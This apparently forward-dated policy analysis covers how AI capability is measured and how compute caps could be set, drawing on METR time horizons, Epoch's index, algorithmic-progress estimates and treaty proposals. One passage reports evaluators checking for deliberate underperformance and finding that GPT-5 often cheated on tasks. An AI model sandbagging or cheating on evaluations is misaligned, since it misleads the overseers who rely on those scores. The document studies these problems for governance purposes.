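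A few tasks can determine whether progress looks normal or extraordinary. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, so it recalculated models' time horizons without them. Most changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from leaving out RE-Bench, five tasks in AI research engineering. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the model really is good at this kind of work.

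There are two defensible readings of how much the horizon grew between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It grew two and a half times on all tasks, more than twice the pace of 2025, and by about half on the private tasks alone, almost exactly the pace of 2025.

The shape of the fitted curve can also distort the estimate. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the formula can only account for this with a flatter curve, which reaches 50% at a longer task. When METR counted every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

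In January 2026, METR noted that its enlarged task set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, therefore fits the trend without the models above 16 hours, which are the ones a compute limit would target.

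A capability test stops working when models get good enough, whereas a method that works for counting 10,000 whales also works for 20,000. OpenAI's latest generation of models exhausted several tests at once. *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software. A more capable model could hardly score higher on any of them.

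Evaluators then have less evidence to rely on. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

METR has since built a harder set of tests, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results from the new set in November and concluded that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

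### Many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's index deals with exhausted tests by linking many benchmarks, currently 41. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams.

Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A model is rated as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark is rated as harder if capable models score poorly on it. These ratings depend on each other, but they can be estimated because many models have taken some of the same benchmarks. If models A and B took one benchmark, and B and C took another, A can be compared with C through B's scores.

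Each benchmark has an S-shaped curve that relates a model's capability to its expected score. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150, a model with a capability of 150 would be expected to score 50%, a model at 160 would score 73%, one at 170 would score 88%, and one at 190 would score 98%. Ten more points of capability add 23 percentage points in the middle of the curve but only about one at the top, so estimating the capability of models near the top requires harder benchmarks.

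Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index values of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The order of the first two depends on the subject. When Epoch calculated the index from software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra scored 164.

Index values have no natural zero, so dividing the top of an interval by the bottom, as for whales or hours, would be meaningless. The index's yearly rise is a better yardstick. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026 Data*, a secondary account, puts it at about 15.5 points, up from roughly eight before 2024. At that rate, the two-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 equals about seven weeks of progress, and it is smaller than the difference between the two ways of calculating the index.

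Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say whether one improvement in AI capability was larger than another, because no measure of capability has units of constant size, as degrees on a thermometer do. Nguyen and Fithian found a clear example in METR's data. They estimated how difficult each task is for AI models and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

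A rule that shrinks a compute allowance in proportion to a model's distance from a danger level treats every point on the capability scale as equal, so stretching the scale differently would change the allowances. A rule with a single cut-off is less affected because it only needs models to be ranked correctly, and the tests are better at ranking models than at measuring the distance between them.

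### What testers get out of a model

The same model can score very differently depending on its setup, including the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR's testers first try several setups on a small group of practice tasks, choose the software, and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then start the roughly 1,000 runs that count toward the result. The result describes the model in that particular setup, and somebody may later find a better setup.

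GPT-6 Astra recently scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. MindStudio, an AI company's blog, reports that the model ran with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models in OpenAI's chart were tested without it. Using the adapter may be fair, since ordinary products work in a similar way. But it may account for part of the apparent gain between generations, and the older models may have been more capable than their scores suggested.

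Models can also distort the result themselves. One that recognises a test might do badly on purpose, for example if it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. METR looked for this when it tested GPT-5. It used AI to review the model's written reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about the model's training. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, but that it had often cheated.

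Cheating makes a score too high and deliberate failure makes it too low, so a regulator cannot apply one standard correction. Cheating is probably easier to find, because testers can inspect a suspicious success and score it again. Testers need the company's cooperation to rule out deliberate failure, and they must trust that the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing.

### High scores and real work

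Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can grade, and developers sometimes train for the benchmarks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give these as two reasons why scores overstate usefulness. They gave models tasks from Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standard they expect of staff. The best models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

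*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none met the standard on any task. The two newest, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied on Epoch's index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the graded work, 17 points below Fable 5.2. A regulator who looked only at the index would have treated the two as about equally capable.

Other tests of professional work rank models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it did poorly at software engineering. Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation, so the 17-point gap Epoch found may reflect that organisation's work more than work in general.

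METR's new tests suggest that weak judgement is part of the explanation. METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers would find useful, but Newsroom America reports that the researchers judged none to be useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Benchmark scores exaggerate some dangers from AI more than others. Scores on neat tasks exaggerate the risk that AI will take over AI research, because poor judgement is a real obstacle in that work. They exaggerate the risk of attacks on computer networks less, because an attack either works or doesn't, much like a benchmark task.

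### From never to every time

Network attacks are also the clearest example of a sudden jump in capability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks for models to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat its small, weakly defended network. GPT-5.6 Sol never beat the hardest one. In December the institute reported that two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the hardest network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, 2026).

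The attack was easier because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the models carried out the attack without human help and did original security research as part of it.

On Epoch's index, GPT-6 Astra is only four points above GPT-5.6 Sol, about three months of progress at the recent rate. A modest rise in general capability can produce a large jump in how often a model completes an attack, because the model must succeed at every one of many steps. Suppose an attack has 20 steps. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it completes the attack 12% of the time, and at 99% it does so 82% of the time.

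An index can follow a smooth trend even when a model's ability to act against a particular target changes abruptly. The advantage of testing the dangerous ability directly is that a success proves the ability exists, whatever the scale, but a failure proves much less. A regulator who had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have had no warning from this test.

### No known maximum growth rate

When the gray whale estimate rose 38% in one winter, scientists knew that births could not explain it. The same rise in AI time horizons would be unremarkable, since it takes about two months at the 2025 pace. There is also no known limit on how fast time horizons can rise.

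In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest AI time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would stay below roughly 15 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. Cotra did not take the estimate literally, because its interval was wide, but concluded that the forecast had been much too cautious. The whale scientists had doubted their count because of a biological limit, but Cotra had no such limit to check the estimate against and doubted the forecast instead. That was reasonable, though results on the private tasks later suggested that much of the increase depended on five unusual tasks.

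AI might have a maximum growth rate that researchers could estimate. Progress needs computing power for experiments as well as ideas, so a shortage of chips could slow it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers such a bottleneck plausible later on, but thinks recent progress has ruled out the strongest versions of this argument, because AI systems have already sped up research about twofold without hitting this bottleneck.

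The evidence for that speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If the people who measure the growth rate did not foresee it doubling, they can hardly say which rate is too high to believe.

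The best AI capability reached so far cannot fall, because the developer can still run the old model. If testers measured the best available model twice and got a much lower result the second time, at least one of the results would be wrong. With whales, a count that doubled in a year would reveal an error, because a population can crash that quickly but cannot double. The check on AI results only identifies suspicious falls, but a regulator would mainly need to check rises, because those would trigger a limit.

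Regulators could also compare several measures and be suspicious of a jump that appears in only one. This would have helped with Opus 4.6. It would not catch an error that all the measures share, like the one in the 1978 ice and air counts of bowheads. AI tests could give similar results and still be wrong if they all missed the same ability or if nobody had yet found the right tools for the model.

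### Are trends more reliable?

One reply is that a limit need not depend on one model's score. Gray whale scientists likewise trust their long series of counts more than any single winter's count. The trend in AI capability has also held up well under criticism. Nguyen and Fithian revised the time horizons of individual models but did not challenge their exponential growth.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in the human times would affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. Yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task length is too high by the same proportion, all horizons are too high by that proportion and the doubling time stays the same.

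ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would seem too short compared with the easy ones, and the trend itself would be wrong.

A regulator with a reliable trend could tolerate a fairly large error in the measured level of capability. At the 2025 pace, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress, so the limit would take effect up to five months early or late. That may be acceptable if the danger level already includes a generous margin.

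However, the pace has increased. Greenblatt puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically and 185 days in 2024, compared with 135 days in 2025. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a month of human work (167 hours) would take 26 months at the historical pace, 17 months at the 2025 pace, and eight months at twice the 2025 pace.

A change in a trend also becomes visible only after several models, and the newest ones may be secret. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see one step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Data on Anthropic's unreleased models made the acceleration much clearer. Anthropic allowed METR to see those data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

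Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold that depends on a trend. It defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI plausibly caused the increase. In early November 2026 the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 times includes values both below and above the threshold, so it is consistent with either view.

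## How far training compute determines capability

A regulator might limit training compute as a proxy for capability, because compute is far easier to measure. This works only as long as the two rise and fall together. Larger training runs produce better models, but developers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, and researchers disagree widely about how fast this happens.

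### Why larger runs produce better models

A developer can spend extra compute on a larger model, on more training data, or on both. A larger model can store more patterns, and more data contains more patterns to learn. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models of different sizes and found that the error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, roughly of this form:

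loss = 1.9 + a × C<sup>−0.093</sup>

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, C is training compute, and a is a constant. The 1.9 is error that no training can remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the loss above 1.9.

Models that predict text better also tend to do better on tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares models' training compute with their scores on the scale that Epoch AI rescaled to make the Epoch Capabilities Index. The results imply that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units if the methods stay the same. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so ten times the compute adds about as much capability as eight months of progress.

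Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. Recent figures are incomplete because most leading developers don't publish them. In mid-2026 the largest known training run was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for the largest models of 2026.

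The compute used in the largest training runs may not keep growing fivefold a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year, so at that pace each record run would take a larger share of the world's chips. Developers have also been lengthening runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months and extending them further no longer makes economic sense.

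Fivefold growth in compute would by itself add about 0.27 units a year, about half of the total gain of 0.55. The other half comes from better methods and data. This split is rough, because Ho and colleagues could measure the effect of compute only in three families of Meta's Llama models. The share due to compute ranges from 35% to 59%, depending on the family.

In individual cases, compute can matter much less than that. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Yet GPT-5 scored 0.56 units higher, about a year's progress, and also beat Grok 4.

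### Effective compute

Researchers combine the two sources of progress in one number, effective compute:

E = C × A

The effective compute of a training run is C × A, where C is the run's training compute and A is the gain in efficiency since a chosen base year. A is measured as how many times more compute the same capability would have taken in the base year. If A triples every year, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP two years after the base year has an effective compute of 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It should produce a model as good as one trained with 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in the base year.

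A fixed cap therefore becomes looser every year. To hold effective compute steady in this example, governments would have to lower the cap from 10<sup>26</sup> to about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within two years.

The formula works badly for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, so distillation does much more to help other developers catch up with little compute than to help the leaders reach capabilities that no model has yet.

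### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

Anson Ho, the lead author of the benchmark study, collected earlier estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and added a personal guess. The lowest figure in the table below comes from an experiment in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, and the highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The last column shows how much the effective compute of a training run at a fixed cap would increase after two years.

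| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Stated range | Gain after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small training experiments | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | 2.5× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1× | – | 4.4× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 estimate | Statistical model of published language models | 3× | 1.5–64× | 9× |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability scores and compute of published models | 6× | 1–50× | 36× |
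| Epoch AI, Ho's guess | Judgement, with post-training included | 10× | 2–50× | 100× |
| MIRI | Lines through the models that reached each capability level with the least compute | 60× | – | 3,600× |

Much of the spread within the 2025 study comes from a single number. Ho and colleagues assume that

capability = k × ln C + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. They first estimate k from models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Then they measure how fast b rises among the best models, which is about 0.297 units a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is e<sup>0.297/k</sup>, or about six times for the average k of 0.168. Because k sits in the exponent, small differences in it matter a great deal. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a gain of four times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20 times. Ho and colleagues are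 suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to leave it out.

Gundlach and colleagues question whether efficiency improves at a single yearly rate. They compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the compute used by leading models in 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better division of compute between model size and data adds a factor of 3.7, and all the other changes they count add a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023. Most of that gain exists only in large training runs.

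On this account, A depends on C and the starting point as well as on the year. Recent models with exponentially growing compute improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. A regulator who chose the LSTM baseline would keep tightening the cap to offset progress that had already stopped.

The weakness of this work is that it extrapolates from small models. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, and a small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the final figure a lot. The study also leaves out reasoning models and relies mostly on other people's estimates for data.

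The podcast's experiment suggests that data is a large omission. Its team trained models with the best-known public methods and data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these gives 44, but using the 2025 design and data together reduced compute by a factor of only about 15. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern. The separate improvements they studied should have multiplied to 21.7 but gave only 7.9 when combined. Multiplying the published benefits of individual innovations would therefore exaggerate progress. The podcast's total may be too low for large models, since the team used at most 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per run and tested the models on fairly easy questions.

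The 60× figure measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that already exists. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that the result comes mainly from a few wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for weak methods. The commenter argues that these models make later ones look extremely efficient by comparison. Catching up still matters to a regulator because it determines how soon a small developer can build what only the largest could build before.

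Ho's guess that algorithmic progress is 10 times a year seems a reasonable middle value for all of training, but its 80% interval, from 2 to 50, is too wide to base a schedule on. The top of that interval is 25 times the bottom, and the difference compounds every year. For estimates of how fast gray whales breed, the top of the interval is about three times the bottom.

### Compute after the main training run

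Developers usually train a model on a huge amount of text, then improve it through post-training. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry analysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove the company's gains for 18 months. A cap that counted only the initial training on text would not have counted any of the compute behind those gains.

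Regulators can close this gap by counting both stages. The European Union's threshold already covers post-training and the compute a developer uses to generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

Other gaps are harder to close. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that distils a smaller model from a larger one need not count the larger model's compute. If a company spends 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on a large model and 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> on a distilled version, the smaller model stays below the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, although it may have most of the larger one's abilities. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. In estimates that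 Ho collected, a single post-training technique has usually improved a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, so a modification that uses well under a third of the original compute could still matter.

Limits on training compute do not cover the compute a model uses while it answers. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with ten times more training compute. Part of that improvement came from post-training and part from the longer answers, and anyone with access to a trained model can pay for even longer answers.

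A developer pays for training once but pays for long reasoning with every answer, and each further improvement in performance tends to need several times more reasoning. A cap on training would therefore still make high capability more expensive to use on a large scale. It would be less of an obstacle to someone who needs only one very good answer, such as a way into a particular computer network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concentrates on the first stage of training but accepts that agreements may later have to cover post-training and the running of models.

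### Would a cap slow the search for better methods?

Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a strict enough limit might slow algorithmic progress too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied this by listing 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in the first stage of training. For each one, Barnett used the original publication to estimate the total compute of the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

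Many of the 36 innovations needed very little compute. Developing the Transformer took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these needed many chips for a short test.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various limits. One kind restricted the total operations a researcher could use in a period, which is a quota rather than a cap on single runs. The other restricted the hardware a researcher could own. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

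However, the requirements are rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total compute used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in this group will take 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by 2028, and a limit at that level might slow progress. That limit would still be far below the compute used in the largest training runs.

The study counts all innovations equally, so it doesn't show whether the half still possible under a compute limit was the more valuable half. It includes only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and much of the later testing at full size, so the true compute is higher than the estimates. But researchers with a tight budget would waste less and might look for different ideas. The study also doesn't cover post-training or secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

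Large-scale testing may be the most serious omission. Ho quotes an OpenAI researcher who says that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ideas can also look bad at small scale but good at large scale, so researchers with little compute might discard a valuable one.

Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress substantially, which is nearly the opposite of Barnett's conclusion. Both could be right, because Barnett measures the compute needed to invent a method, while Gundlach and colleagues measure the compute needed to benefit from it. Researchers under a strict limit could have invented the Transformer in 2017, but in small runs it would have improved efficiency by a factor of perhaps 10 or 30, rather than the 352 that larger runs made possible. A cap at the present frontier would have a weaker effect, since developers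 could keep the gains they already have and would lose only those that appear in still larger runs.

### How accurate the compute figure is

The European Union's threshold comes with the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). In them, the European Commission describes two ways to calculate training compute:

- From the hardware: C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the chips' maximum speed, and U the share of that speed they actually reach.
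- From the model: C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training.

The first formula gives 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for a model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time, with a maximum speed of 989 trillion operations a second per chip and an assumed U of 50%. If the actual U was 40%, that figure is a quarter too high. The second formula gives 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion weights trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. This formula suits only large models that use all their weights for every token.

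The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A company could report 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just under the threshold, when the true figure was 1.17 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Still, the error is small for this purpose. It is about twice as wide as the interval for the latest gray whale count, but much narrower than the twelvefold interval for a model's time horizon. Training compute usually grows fivefold a year, so a 30% error equals about two months of growth.

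Outsiders' estimates of training compute are much less accurate. When a company publishes no details, Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. In a test on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, presumably because the model was unusually efficient. The method doesn't work for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on the compute they use while answering. Because the estimates are derived from capability, they also can't be used to test whether compute predicts it. A regulator would therefore need the developers' own records of training compute.

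### The dispute over compute as a proxy

In 2024, shortly after the European Union and the United States adopted compute thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended them as a first filter. They argued that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can estimate it before training, and that others can check it. They thought large training runs should lead to closer examination, and that the results, not compute alone, should determine which safety measures a model needs.

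The same year, the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the thresholds were short-sighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. She reasoned that small models were increasingly outperforming larger ones, and that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, so any fixed threshold would soon be wrong.

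Later evidence supports much of Hooker's criticism. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission co-written by Heim, found that the link between capability and compute in the first stage of training had weakened. It lists post-training data from other models, longer reasoning and frequent updates among the causes. The study still calls compute the best measure available before a model's release, but recommends using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a particular level of capability.

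The European threshold already fits that aim less well than it did. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and another 22 that might be. This fault is tolerable in a filter because a developer can try to convince the Commission that its model is not among the most capable, and the Commission can add dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

If a compute cap alone decides which models developers may build, nobody examines the models below it, even though those models become more capable every year. Governments could still restrict compute, much as whaling quotas restrict the number of whales struck, but they would have to revise the cap using tests of what models near it can do. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary too widely for governments to use them to decide how fast to lower the cap.

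## Setting a compute limit from measured trends

European Union law sets a compute threshold and includes a power to change it, and several draft treaties do the same for a compute cap. None of them contains a formula like the ones the IWC's scientists built, so each change would depend on judgement at the time. Regulators could write such a formula for AI training, but current estimates would make its results very uncertain.

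### Numbers already in law

The European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months.

The two reasons support opposite changes. Better algorithms let a smaller run produce the same capability, which supports lowering the threshold. More efficient hardware makes large runs ordinary, which supports raising it if the aim is to pick out the few most advanced models. A threshold used as a filter can sensibly rise with the largest runs, but a cap that rose with them would not limit them.

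The United States was the first to have a threshold, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* traces to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

In its last days, the Biden administration also published a rule on chip exports, the nearest thing yet to a compute quota. Close allies could buy American AI chips without a national limit, and rivals such as China could buy almost none. Most other countries each got an allocation for 2025–2027 equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That threshold could move, because closed models weaker than the best open model were exempt. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in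 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

The allocations reflected how much the US government trusted each country. Officials had no estimate of how much computing was safe, so the allocations resembled a whale quota that governments had divided without first counting the whales. The threshold for model weights did follow a trend in capability, but only upward, because there was little point in guarding a model weaker than one anyone could download.

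### Proposed caps and who could change them

Proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) show in *How to Catch a GPU*. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions 10<sup>25</sup> as a possible starting point. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute chose 10<sup>27</sup> in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025), and so did a group led by the campaigner Andrea Miotti. Miotti had earlier helped write *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), whose proposed cap started at 10<sup>24</sup>.

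A cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP is twice the largest training run known in mid-2026, so it would mainly prevent further growth. A cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would force developers to train much smaller models than they do now. At least 50 models had passed that level by mid-2025. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, people could keep using those models but could train them further with no more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

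MIRI defends the lower figure in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. It compares AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It also expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, by which time runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would produce better models. MIRI accepts that too low a cap would waste a great deal of value.

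The gap between the proposals is smaller than it looks if training methods improve quickly. If they became ten times more efficient each year, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP three years from now would produce as good a model as a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today.

The proposals also differ in how the number could change:

| Proposal | Cap (FLOP) | Who could change it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
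| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | 10<sup>24</sup> | Member states, which meet yearly to review it, and later an international agency | Falling compute needs; proof that developers can build human-level AI safely |
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> | The head of a technical body for 30 days, then the United States and China together | Monitoring and tests of smaller, permitted models |
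| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10<sup>25</sup> | Regulators, with an expert panel | Broad capability tests |
| Keep the Future Human | 10<sup>27</sup> | An international agency, in agreement with member states | Better algorithms, for a lower cap; strong safety guarantees, for a higher one |

The proposal by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a regular survey. It would let developers train models with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP if inspectors approved each run. The technical body could then test the resulting models to measure how much capability developers were getting from a permitted amount of compute.

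Its head could lower the cap at once in an emergency. But after 30 days the old cap would return unless both the United States and China approved the change, so either could undo the cut by refusing. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant of the draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the decision to a council of 15 countries. If they can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a simple majority decides. That is much easier to reach than the three-quarters majority the IWC requires, but the United States and China might be less willing to join a treaty under which other countries could outvote them.

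Raising a cap is a separate problem. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified when its purpose would be achieved and the treaty would end. Finke recommends that governments set a fixed period and create a new organisation at its start. At the end of the period, the organisation would specify the conditions for safe development, and governments would then raise the cap in steps.

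This gives the organisation time to learn before it commits itself. But it would face pressure from both sides. Companies would work to meet the conditions regardless of what the conditions were for, and opponents of AI might try to keep the cap even after development had become safe. A fixed date may not settle such a dispute, as the IWC's missed 1990 deadline suggests.

### Lowering the cap as methods improve

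The simplest formula would hold effective compute steady. If efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, governments divide the cap by a each year:

cap after t years = starting cap / a<sup>t</sup>

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a cap of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> within two years. If the yearly gain were twofold, the cap would have to fall to 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If it were sixfold, the cap would have to fall to 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup>, a ninth of the twofold figure.

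More recent estimates are even further apart. Anson Ho's guess for all of training is a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. A rule modeled on whaling quotas would choose a cautious point in that range. The commercial whaling formula uses the 40th percentile and the American one uses the 20th. For AI, the danger is a high gain, so the equivalent points are the 60th and 80th percentiles. These are gains of about 14 and 29 times per year if the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

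| Yearly gain assumed | Cap after one year | Cap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (10th percentile) | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10 (central guess) | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> |
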